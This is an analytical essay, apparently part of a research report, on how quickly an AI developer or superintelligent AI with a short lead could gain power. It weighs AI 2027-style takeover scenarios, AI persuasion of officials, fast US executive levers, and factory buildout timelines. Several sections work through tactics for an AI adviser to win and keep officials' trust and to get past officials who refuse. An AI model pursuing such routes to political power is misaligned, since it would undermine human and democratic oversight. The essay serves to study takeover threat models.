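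The robot production figure in *AI 2027*, a million a month or 12 million a year, looks the most optimistic. Denain and Rivière considered 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible only by the end of 2030, though *AI 2027* does not specify the kind of robot, and its factories have superintelligent managers. Even if humanoid makers began 2028 at ten times their 2025 output, they would have to double production about every two months to reach a million a month by December.

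Kokotajlo and Lifland describe industry converting to robots about five times faster than it converted to weapons in the Second World War, and call this a reasonable but very uncertain guess. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives the example of Ford's Willow Run factory, which was making a bomber an hour three years after the government asked for it. At five times the speed, that would take about seven months. Alexander admits he is sceptical that a superintelligence could do in one year what took three in the 1940s. If he is right, the political stage would precede the factories by even longer, and the takeover would come later than 2030.

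Another weakness of these scenarios is the size of the lead they assume. Kastner says a single group would find it harder to act against the government and civil society if other developers stayed close behind. Several companies were competing for first place at the start of 2026, so the AI Futures Project wrote another scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two American rivals are only one month behind. A one-month lead is too short for most of the political steps in either of the earlier stories. Officials could also ask a competing AI for a second opinion.

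### How persuasive could an AI become?

A critic of takeover scenarios argues that Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler won followers through personal presence and a record of achievement, and that an AI communicating by text or video may never inspire such loyalty. The AI could use a human front man, but it would then depend on him, or it could rely on bribes, but governments could freeze its money. The critic also asks how an AI would learn to manage large groups of people, since humans need years of practice and many clever people never become good at it.

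In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander regards charisma as an ordinary skill that an AI could learn, perhaps using an attractive avatar on video calls. He compares it with running: if physics limited everyone to 15 miles an hour, many good athletes would reach that speed and tie. Instead, Usain Bolt is clearly faster than other runners, which suggests that human speed is not close to a physical limit. Bill Clinton's charm is similarly exceptional, so Alexander thinks it would be a strange coincidence if nothing could be more charming.

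The argument makes it likely that superhuman charm is possible, but it doesn't show how much the extra charm would achieve. In the experiments on political conversations, AI's modest advantage over elite debaters disappeared when the AI was held to human speed and length. The critic's point about front men applies more to *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, where an AI works through human proxies, than to *AI 2027*, where officials talk to the AI openly and like what it does for them.

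### How the authors have changed their forecasts

*AI 2027* described the course of events its authors thought most likely, not their median forecast. When they published it, their median estimates for when AI would match humans generally ranged from 2028 to 2035. They also thought progress from automated research engineers to superhuman AI could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than in the story.

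Their forecasts moved later, then earlier again. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and revised the figure to about 75 percent in July. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that forecast timelines shortened slightly more in August.

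The largest change in forecasts came on 10 November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached five months later in the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them, including Kokotajlo, now expect AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

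Others have made similar changes to their forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, though many people remain sceptical. The new forecasts rely largely on evidence about AI research at one company, and outsiders cannot see most of that evidence.

They also concern only what AI will be able to do. METR measured the pace of research, so its report gives no reason to expect that winning a minister's trust will take less time or that a presidential election will come earlier. If research speeds up but politics does not, a three-month lead will allow more technical progress but the same number of political steps, such as committee meetings.

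## Which political levers could move within months?

Some officials can change policy at any time, without waiting for an election or a committee. A political lever is a formal or informal power to change what a state does, such as the power to issue executive orders, appoint officials or award contracts. A company with an AI lead holds almost none of these levers, so it has to work through the people who do.

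### Ten levers and their times

The table covers the United States. The shortest legal time starts when the holder has decided to act and has a text ready.

| Lever | Who holds it | Shortest legal time | Recent example and its time | What reverses it | What it can deliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | president | same day | AI security order, June 2026: at least 25 days from draft to signature | another order, or a court | instructions to federal agencies |
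| Tariffs and sanctions under existing laws | president | same day | 10 percent tariff, February 2026: 4 days from signature to collection | one signature, or a court | pressure on foreign companies and governments |
| Defense Production Act | president and departments | same day | reporting duty for AI developers, October 2023: about 90 days | one signature | priority for government orders, information from companies |
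| Government contract | departments | same day, once both sides agree | OpenAI's deal for classified networks, February 2026: hours after the ban on Claude | cancellation by the government | revenue, and a place in officials' daily work |
| Interim rule | regulatory agency | on publication | remote access to AI chips, November 2026: 3 days from public display to effect | suspension by the same agency | binding duties for private companies |
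| Non-enforcement | agency or president | same day | AI Diffusion Rule, May 2025: one announcement | a decision to start enforcing | relief from a rule |
| Acting appointment | president | same day | Social Security, February 2025: within days | dismissal | command of an agency's staff and systems |
| Informal advice | anyone the decision-maker listens to | none | changes to the AI security order, May 2026: under two weeks | loss of favour | the wording of someone else's decision |
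| Amendment to a bill already moving | a few negotiators in Congress | days | senators' right to sue over phone records, November 2025: 3 days from published text to law | another law | a legal right or a sum of money |
| Agreement between governments without ratification | president and a foreign leader | same day | trade truce with China, October 2025: 11 days to take effect | withdrawal by either side | a mutual easing of restrictions |

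Most of these decisions can legally take effect the day they are made. The delay comes before, while staff write the text and officials argue over it, or afterward, while other people carry it out. For example, President Trump used the Defense Production Act on 27 March 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators. GM had already begun preparing and shipped the first machines three weeks later, but the full order of 30,000 took until the end of August.

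Standing powers are also limited by the laws that grant them. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the 1977 emergency law Trump had used for many of his tariffs did not authorise tariffs. The same day, Trump signed a new 10 percent tariff under a 1974 trade law. It took effect four days later, but that law allows such tariffs for only 150 days unless Congress extends them.

A court can block an executive order within a day of its signing. On 27 March 2025 Trump signed an order against the law firm WilmerHale that limited its lawyers' access to government buildings and threatened its clients' contracts. Judge Richard Leon blocked parts of the order the next day. Two months later he declared it unconstitutional, according to the newsletter Executive Functions.

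Appointments are quick only when they don't need Senate confirmation. An acting official can start at once but can usually serve no more than 210 days. Permanent heads of major agencies need confirmation, and so will the security chief of the software company Palantir, whom Trump has nominated to lead the government's cybersecurity agency.

Amending a bill is the only quick lever on the list that produces ordinary law. In November 2025 Senate leaders added a provision to the bill that ended a government shutdown. It let senators sue for at least $500,000 if investigators secretly obtained their phone records. The bill became law three days after the text appeared. The House voted 426–0 a week later to repeal the provision, but repeal also needed the Senate's approval. This method works best when the amendment goes unnoticed. When the House put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into Trump's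 budget bill in May 2025, the AI industry's critics had six weeks to organise against it, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

Other governments have similar powers. In December 2025, EU member states used an emergency economic clause in the EU treaties to freeze about €210 billion of Russian central bank assets indefinitely, nine days after the European Commission proposed it. The clause required only a qualified majority of member states and no vote by the European Parliament.

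### The rule on remote access to AI chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent advanced American chips that it could not buy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, the new rule narrows this position without abandoning it.

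The rule applies to the chips rather than to the rental. A company now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to firms with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the threshold is

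12,000,000 / (989 × 16) ≈ 760 chips.

That number is tiny for a leading AI company, so the rule covers nearly any rental that would help train a competitive model.

How fast the government acted depends on where one starts counting.

| Starting point | Time until the rule took effect on 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| The rule goes on public display, 16 November | 3 days |
| Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigns | under two weeks |
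| The press reports that officials are working on a rule, late August | about 12 weeks |
| A member of Congress introduces a bill on the same subject, 7 April 2025 | 19 months |

Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese businesswoman who had led Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The text of the rule was older than the scandal, although *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to it. In The Information, *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* described a small group working on the rule in August, and *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that officials were finishing it by 12 November. Huang's resignation probably hurried the last stage. An adviser who first called the government that week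 would have had a few days to change a nearly final text.

The bill would have given the government explicit power over remote access. According to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to a Senate committee. The margin suggests that the idea faced little open opposition, but only the House had passed the bill when the rule appeared.

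BIS could move faster because Congress had already given it the power in 2018. The 2018 law exempts export controls from the usual notice, public comment and waiting period, as BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) explains in connection with another rule. BIS is taking comments on the remote-access rule until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

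Very few people had to agree to the rule. In its announcement, the Commerce Department's BIS (2026) described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president. The Treasury and Commerce had been quarrelling. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Treasury secretary had accused Commerce of acting too late against Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Anyone who had spent the autumn lobbying the Commerce officials who normally sign export rules would have been lobbying the wrong department.

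Data centres that already served Chinese firms have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. For those firms, the rule's full effect therefore comes nearly six months after the first reports that it was being drafted. The rule slows an American AI leader's Chinese rivals, which could lengthen the lead, but it gives the leader no new factory or computing power.

### Musk's Department of Government Efficiency

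Despite its name, Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was a temporary organisation inside the White House. It entered federal agencies faster than any other outside group in recent American history. The days below are counted from Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Trump creates DOGE by executive order and tells agencies to open their unclassified records and systems to it |
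| 1 and 3 | The Treasury appoints two DOGE staff |
| 4 | The Treasury's chief of staff asks for access to its payment systems, and the acting secretary refuses |
| 17 | One of the two DOGE staff leaves the Treasury |
| 19 | A judge blocks DOGE's access to Treasury records |
| 130 | Musk leaves the government |
| 137 | The Supreme Court lets DOGE use Social Security records |

The Treasury's payment systems handle most of the government's payments, including tax refunds and benefits. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of the administration, reports in *Agency Breakdown Treasury Department* (2026) that the chief of staff wanted DOGE to have access to them so it could freeze foreign aid payments. The acting secretary, David Lebryk, a career official, replied that he did not believe the Treasury had the legal authority to stop a payment that another agency had properly approved.

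Lebryk's refusal lasted about a week. His superiors didn't have to change his mind, because they could replace him. He left at the end of January, and DOGE gained access to the payment systems. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) found that one DOGE employee could view, copy and print data in three of them. It also found that the Treasury gave the other DOGE employee the duties of the fiscal assistant secretary, which had been Lebryk's regular job.

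Zero Day's *Court Documents Shed New Light on DOGE Access and Activity* recounts an early claim by the journalist Josh Marshall that one DOGE employee had rewritten code in the payment systems to create new ways of blocking payments. GAO found that staff had mistakenly given him the ability to change data in one system for a time, but found no evidence that he had changed any.

The pattern was similar elsewhere. By mid-February, OPB (2025) was describing DOGE's access to federal agencies as "virtually unfettered". According to a lawsuit summarised in WORLD's *Supreme Court sides with DOGE on Social Security*, an acting commissioner at the Social Security Administration agreed to DOGE's request after the previous one left.

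Courts delayed DOGE at some agencies but not others. Unions asked a judge to keep it out of the Labor Department, and the judge refused two days later, according to the Economic Policy Institute, which had joined the suit. The next day, a different judge blocked it at the Treasury after 19 Democratic state attorneys general sued, according to Fortune (2025). A third judge restricted its access to Social Security data that spring, but the Supreme Court lifted the restriction on 6 June (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Gives DOGE Access to Social Security Data*, 2025), a week after Musk left.

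Musk had no obvious legal authority to give up. He worked as a special government employee, a status for temporary experts that allows 130 days of work in a year, and The Guardian's *Salutes, Maga hats and mass layoffs* (2025) put his time in the job at 130 days. An article on Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, argues that he was a "functionary" who assisted the president and was never an officer of the United States. Opponents went to court over whether he had exercised an officer's powers without a proper appointment, and were still trying to question him about it in February 2026, eight months after he left.

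DOGE reached the Treasury within days of the inauguration, which would fit easily within a three-month lead. But its first request for access to the payment systems came six months and 11 days after Musk endorsed Trump. If an AI company had started from Musk's position with a six-month lead, the lead would have run out just before its people gained access. Much of that wait was for the inauguration.

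DOGE was far better at closing agencies and shedding staff than at producing anything. Musk had talked of cutting $2 trillion from federal spending, but in April 2025 he claimed only $150 billion, a figure that fact-checkers disputed. The government did shut its foreign aid agency, USAID, and tens of thousands of staff left other departments. This might encourage an AI leader that wanted to remove a regulator, but one that wanted the state to build something for it would need those staff.

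### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The ban on Claude, which followed Anthropic's refusal to drop two restrictions on its use, is a good test of how fast government contracts can change. In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. On 9 January 2026 defence secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department 180 days to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. But on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree.

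Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude on the government's terms. He also threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would keep military contractors from using Claude in their defence work. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the first treated Claude as essential to national security and the second as a danger to it.

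The deadline passed on 27 February. Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label, and within hours OpenAI had a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI already had a Pentagon contract and a relationship with the people making the decision. It revised the deal's terms a few days later, after critics objected that they could allow domestic surveillance.

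Reversing the decision took longer than making it and only partly succeeded. OpenAI had its contract on the night of the announcement. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and a federal judge in California blocked the ban and the label on 26 March, 27 days after the announcement. In April, within six weeks of the announcement, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second version of the label, which rested on a different law.

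The Pentagon's use of Anthropic's models gave the company no control over Hegseth or Trump. Claude was hard to replace, so the Pentagon chose to remove it gradually, which gave Anthropic some time but did not change the policy.

### What fits into three, six and twelve months

The next table sorts the levers by lead. The middle column is for an actor whose advice the decision-maker already takes. The last column is for a newcomer who needs three months to get a hearing and earn some trust, an optimistic figure for most outsiders.

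| AI lead | Existing adviser | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | executive orders, tariffs and sanctions, non-enforcement, acting appointments, new terms for an approved supplier, amendments to moving bills, agreements that suspend restrictions | almost nothing |
| 6 months | also interim rules written from scratch, and Defense Production Act orders for goods that existing factories can make | what an existing adviser could do in three |
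| 12 months | also posts that need Senate confirmation, and contracts for suppliers new to government if approval goes smoothly | what an existing adviser could do in six |

Interim rules are in the second row because the remote-access rule took at least twelve weeks from the start of drafting, and officials had been working for some weeks before the press noticed. A simpler rule could be quicker. Amendments are in the first row only on the assumption that a suitable bill is about to pass, which an actor cannot arrange.

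The levers in the top row mostly stop something, permit it, or move it from one company to another. They don't raise much new money, because Congress controls spending, and they don't build power plants. A president could waive some of a plant's permits within a week, but its turbine would still take years to arrive.

### Why quick decisions are often easy to undo

In the cases above, a handful of people already in office control the fastest levers. Trump, Hegseth, the Treasury secretary and their immediate staff made nearly all the decisions. Veto player theory explains why these levers are fast. It also predicts that they are easy to reverse, because someone who can adopt a policy alone can usually drop it alone.

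Export controls can change within months. On 30 September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted foreign companies to firms those companies own. China objected strongly. Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed a trade truce on 30 October, and BIS suspended the rule on 10 November, after 41 days. It has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. BIS could suspend the remote-access rule too. Trump left to meet Xi on the day it came out, and told reporters that he understood both sides of the argument.

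The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, hardly took effect. It came into force in the last week of the Biden administration. Companies generally had to comply by 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Two days before that date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally repeal most of it until the remote-access rule 18 months later. Morrison Foerster notes that companies spent that time unsure which parts still applied. Trump ended Biden's reporting duty for AI developers, which rested on the Defense Production Act, with one signature on his first day in office.

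Some quick decisions are hard to reverse. The amendment on senators' phone records passed in three days, but removing it took a new law. Other decisions are easy to reverse on paper but very hard in practice. A court can reinstate a dismissed employee who has taken another job and moved away, but it can't restore a clinic that closed when its American funding stopped, and nobody can make a person who copied a database forget its contents.

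Decisions that are easy to reverse can still last a long time. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it, because ending it would look like a concession and renewing it takes only a signature. A short notice period matters only if someone in office wants to use it. The examples here come from public fights, which attract lawsuits and reversals. Most executive orders and contracts get much less attention, so they are probably reversed less often.

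The main danger for the holder of a short lead is that the current president will change his mind, rather than that the next one will reverse his decisions. Trump reversed or postponed several of the decisions above within weeks, usually in response to China, the markets or another adviser.

### Which levers persuasion could reach

Persuasion alone comes closest to being enough when one official already has the legal power to act and nobody else has to do much. The clearest example is deciding not to enforce a rule. Suspending a rule, choosing an acting agency head and signing an order that only cancels an earlier one are nearly as simple. In these cases, an AI adviser would have to convince the official, or the two or three people the official consults, and could write the necessary document in minutes.

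New restrictions also need legal authority, and persuading the president does not create it, as the Supreme Court's tariff decision showed. An AI could help by searching decades of statutes for a power that nobody has used lately. The switch to the 1974 trade law suggests that having an alternative ready is valuable. The AI would then have to persuade government lawyers, some of whom will refuse, as Lebryk did. His case suggests that an actor should try to persuade someone senior enough to replace whoever refuses.

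Other levers need people to carry them out. DOGE could use its access only because it had staff in the agencies. The remote-access rule will work only if BIS has enough officials to examine licence applications and find out who is really renting the chips. An AI could do part of this work if agencies let it into their systems, but that access would first require a contract or an order.

Contracts and large Defense Production Act purchases, such as the $489 million ventilator purchase, need money that Congress has already approved. An AI company has an advantage here over others trying to persuade officials, because it sells something officials want. In February 2026, OpenAI had a product ready on the evening its competitor lost the Pentagon as a customer, and it did not need to talk the Pentagon into an unfamiliar idea. Hegseth and Trump had created that opening themselves.

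## How do political influence and physical buildout depend on each other?

OpenAI had models ready for the Pentagon partly because it had data centres to run them. Those data centres exist because governments granted permits, allowed grid connections and, in many states, cut taxes. Some of the delay in building is therefore time spent waiting for government decisions, and what an actor can do with political influence depends partly on what someone has already built.

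### How much of building is waiting for permission

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a 100-megawatt AI data centre takes almost twice as long to go from project approval to first operation in some countries as in others.

| Country | Months |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
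| Germany | 42 |

Builders install much the same equipment everywhere, so most of the 18-month gap between the United States and Germany probably comes from grid connections and regulation. These rough estimates leave out early planning and land permits, so the full political delay is longer. The American estimate also assumes a favourable state such as Texas. In the UAE, officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first. An American developer has to deal with utilities, a regional grid operator, regulators, landowners and local governments, several of which can block the project.

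Approval is a large part of the wait for new power plants. In 2024, American plants of more than 20 megawatts waited a median of 30 months for approval to connect to the grid, then about 35 more to start operating. The second stage took only 11 months for plants completed in 2007. Part of that increase comes from equipment delays rather than politics, since large transformers now take more than two years to arrive. AI could speed up some of the approval work, and the American Public Power Association reports that many grid operators are adopting it for their connection studies.

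Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre $543 million over its life. That is nearly four times what Fairshake and its affiliates spent on the 2024 elections, so a company has good reason to spend heavily on politics even if it only opens one data centre sooner.

Even a president can't simply order faster grid connections for data centres. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission told grid operators to fix their rules on data centres, but stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted. In October it rejected most of a plan from PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, partly because the plan intruded on the states' powers (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).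 PJM then proposed to study new data centres and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Five months after the June order, the proposed improvement was therefore a review that would take as long as a twelve-month AI lead lasts.

Local governments can also withdraw their consent. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports that community opposition stopped 16 American projects worth about $64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven projects a year earlier. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and used zoning bans against four, and developers withdrew the other five. By 4 November voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres, 46 of them in favour of tighter controls (Greenwood (2026), *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm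 backlash*). Loudoun County in Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the country, then paused approvals for data centres and electrical substations for 12 months (Cornfield (2026), *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*). New York had already paused, for up to a year, state environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more (Brookings, *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*).

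So far these bans have barely slowed projects already under way. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* describes an audit by SemiAnalysis, which expected delays to 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in areas with bans. Companies expect to open 38 gigawatts across the country in 2027. The audit came before the midterms and left out a pause in Texas, so the delayed capacity may grow. But most bans didn't apply to the site, permit or timetable of the projects they were meant to stop. They therefore pose little threat to a leader with half-finished sites, though a leader that needs new sites may first have to persuade a county board.

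### A gas terminal in under 200 days

Germany cut this kind of delay in 2022. Planners had identified Wilhelmshaven, on the North Sea coast, as a possible site for importing liquefied natural gas in the 1970s, but nobody built a terminal. In February 2022, as Russia prepared to invade Ukraine, Chancellor Olaf Scholz gave up on a new Russian gas pipeline and turned to liquefied gas. Parliament passed a special law in ten days, according to Bird & Bird's *German LNG-Terminals*. The law sped up approvals, contract awards and legal reviews, and allowed exemptions from environmental impact assessments (IEA's *LNG Acceleration Act (LNG-G)*). The terminal opened that December. Getting from planning to commissioning took less than 200 days, including five months for 26 kilometres of pipeline, according to the German Federal Government's *Liquefied natural gas (LNG) terminal opens in Wilhelmshaven*.

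Two hundred days would fit into a twelve-month lead and slightly overrun a six-month one. But permits had not been the only obstacle, as the energy company Uniper had shelved the project in 2020 because it thought market conditions were unsuitable, according to The National's *Germany ready for winter with 'speedy' new gas terminal tapping global market* (2022). Germany also avoided the slowest part of construction by chartering a ship that turns liquefied gas back into gas on board. The onshore terminal at Stade, which the same law covers, was not due until 2027, according to S&P Global.

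The law shortened the wait by months, and using a ship avoided years of construction. A government could similarly help an AI company by waiving permits for a data centre housed in an empty factory and powered by trailer-mounted turbines. *AI 2027* assumes waivers on a far larger scale in its special economic zones.

### Does influence last without wealth or force?

The argument for winning over officials first is that a government already commands far more than an AI leader could build in a year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put 2026 spending on computing clusters by the big American technology companies at about $670 billion. The federal government spends about ten times as much each year and has more than a million people in uniform. Someone who controlled the officials in charge would have factories and an army without waiting to build them.

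That control works only if people lower down obey. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and proclaimed a nationalist official, Wolfgang Kapp, chancellor. The elected government fled, but civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike shut down the city. Kapp gave up after four days. An adviser who works through a lawful president would meet less resistance, because most officials obey orders that look legal and the president can replace many of those who don't. For example, David Lebryk's refusal at the Treasury delayed DOGE by only about a week.

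AI might eventually make such refusals harmless. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that authoritarian rulers have needed skilled workers, who may demand political rights, and effective armies, which may become rivals for power. Automation could reduce rulers' dependence on both, but only after a long buildout.

Influence also tends to weaken when someone else owns the growing part of the economy. In an interview with Wilbin, the AI researcher David Duvenaud gives the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. Once-absolute kings became figureheads. But the decline was slow. The House of Lords could veto bills until 1911, 140 years after Richard Arkwright began building his first water-powered cotton mill. Legal authority like the Lords' can survive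 for generations with little else to support it, whereas an adviser has only influence and may lose it within days, as Musk did. Even if an adviser keeps a president's favour, the next president may cancel everything.

For the holder of a short lead, the nearest danger is a rival that persuades the same officials back. Suppose the leader needs *a* months to gain an official's trust, the rival's AI catches up after *L* months, and the rival then needs *r* months to gain the same official's trust. The leader's advice goes unchallenged for

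*L* − *a* + *r* months.

If the leader is six months ahead and each side needs three months to gain an official's trust, the leader has six months of influence before the rival can match it. The time needed to gain trust delays the leader at first, but later it delays the rival too. If the rival's lobbyists already know the official, *r*, the time the rival needs to gain trust, is zero, and the leader has only three months. In that case, a leader only three months ahead would have no such period.

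The rival may not have to catch up, since the persuasion experiments suggest that a model some months behind could argue almost as well. The rival's task is also easier if it only wants to block something.

The leader should therefore use its months of influence to secure gains that a rival cannot reverse just by making a better argument, such as finished buildings, delivered chips or export controls that slow the rival down. But physical assets protect the leader better against competitors than against its own government. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a government can more easily regulate, inspect and bargain with a company that has sunk capital into its territory than one that serves it from abroad.

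### How much can AI speed up each route?

Suppose a political lever takes ten months. Eight of these are fixed waiting and human deliberation, such as notice periods, a committee's calendar and the weeks officials need to make up their minds. The other two months go on research and drafting. If AI does that work *s* times as fast, the total is

8 + 2/*s* months.

An AI that drafts ten times as fast cuts the total to 8.2 months. Even an AI that drafts instantly cuts it only to 8, saving two months. In general, if a share *f* of the time is fixed, the whole process can speed up by a factor of at most 1/*f*, which here is 1.25. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

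The same reasoning applies to a factory. The table uses 24 months for a Western factory and 9 for a fast Chinese one. The fixed months are guesses, and for a factory they include permits, inspections and deliveries that nobody can hurry.

| Route | Fixed months | Total today | Other work 2 times as fast | Other work 10 times as fast | Other work instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political lever | 8 | 10 | 9 | 8.2 | 8 |
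| Western factory, a quarter fixed | 6 | 24 | 15 | 7.8 | 6 |
| Western factory, half fixed | 12 | 24 | 18 | 13.2 | 12 |
| Chinese factory, two-thirds fixed | 6 | 9 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 6 |
| Order from a president who already trusts the adviser | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

At today's speeds, the lever is faster than both Western factories and slightly slower than the Chinese one. If AI cannot shorten a quarter of the time a Western factory takes, the factory becomes faster than the lever once AI makes the rest of the work more than eight times as fast. If AI cannot shorten half of that time, the factory always remains slower. The presidential order is the fastest route however much AI speeds up the work.

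The eightfold threshold assumes that AI speeds up both routes equally, which is unlikely. Drafting needs only software, while faster construction needs robots or many more workers. If drafting became instant but construction only twice as fast, the lever would take 8 months and the first Western factory 15 months. For the factory to be finished first, its builders would have to work more than nine times as fast as today. Forethought expects that building factories in weeks would cost far more and probably require significant technological progress.

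Delays treated as fixed can also change. In 2008 a crisis cut the political wait for the bank rescue to 18 days, and Germany's gas law removed months from a construction schedule. For a developer who cannot start work without a permit, seeking a waiver makes sense if getting it takes less time than it saves. Political influence is therefore most useful to builders who already have it. If a waiver removes six months of waiting, a company whose friend in office can grant it in one month saves five months, while a newcomer who needs ten months to get it saves no time.

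These totals count only the time until the factory opens, when it has made almost nothing. A fair comparison would also include the months it needs to produce a useful stock. Adding them favours political influence, unless the influence is being used to get something built.

### Do authoritarian states have an advantage in building?

In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage once robots build more robots. They ask whether such a regime could lose the race to advanced AI and still become the dominant industrial power.

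A simple calculation makes this plausible. Suppose China develops the necessary AI nine months after the United States but needs only nine months to open its first robot factory, while an American company needs 24. China would start production in month 18 and the United States in month 24.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that China can override local opposition, speed up permits and direct capital in ways that democracies rarely match. China's electricity generation rose from a third of the American level in 2000 to nearly two and a half times that level in 2024. Wen (2015), in *The Making of an Economic Superpower*, treats China's rapid industrialisation as a challenge to the theory that growth depends on inclusive political institutions.

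Davidson and MacAskill also discuss why twice a rival's GDP could mean 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. If so, the twofold lead in output from a twelve-month head start would matter much more than it first appears. But a country that doubles its output by building more of the same factories has not gained 30 years of technology. The American economy is already several times the size of Russia's, yet Russia's nuclear weapons still deter the United States.

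Several facts cast doubt on the authoritarian advantage itself. Regime type explains little of the variation in how long data centres take to build. The UAE is only two months faster than the United States, while the United States is 18 months faster than Germany, another democracy. OpenAI opened the first phase of its data centre in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months. An American robot maker could convert a car plant in 6 to 10 months, which would put the United States ahead of China again in the calculation above.

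Fast permits are also of limited use to a country that lacks the parts it needs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China made only 1 to 4 percent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, and that it has more than enough land and power for every chip it can make. A shortage of parts matters less for robots, since Chinese firms already make most of their robot components in China.

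Central control also makes large mistakes more likely, because a planner who can override every objection may quickly build the wrong thing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues blame the Chernobyl disaster and the destruction of the Aral Sea partly on secrecy, targets set from above and a reluctance to report bad news.

Regulation may also slow democracies less than it seems. According to Forethought's notes on its interview with Binder, his estimate of roughly annual doubling holds even under heavy regulation. The notes add that competition makes restraint hard to sustain. A democracy that saw a rival pulling ahead might relax its rules, as Germany did when it needed gas.

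No country could dominate by building alone, either. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. In the essay's most likely case, the United States and its allies extend their controls on AI chips and outgrow the authoritarian countries. One commenter on the essay thought even a small nation could do so with a large enough head start, provided nobody attacked it or imposed a severe trade embargo. Either way, the country would need diplomats to hold an alliance together or keep its enemies from acting while it built its factories.
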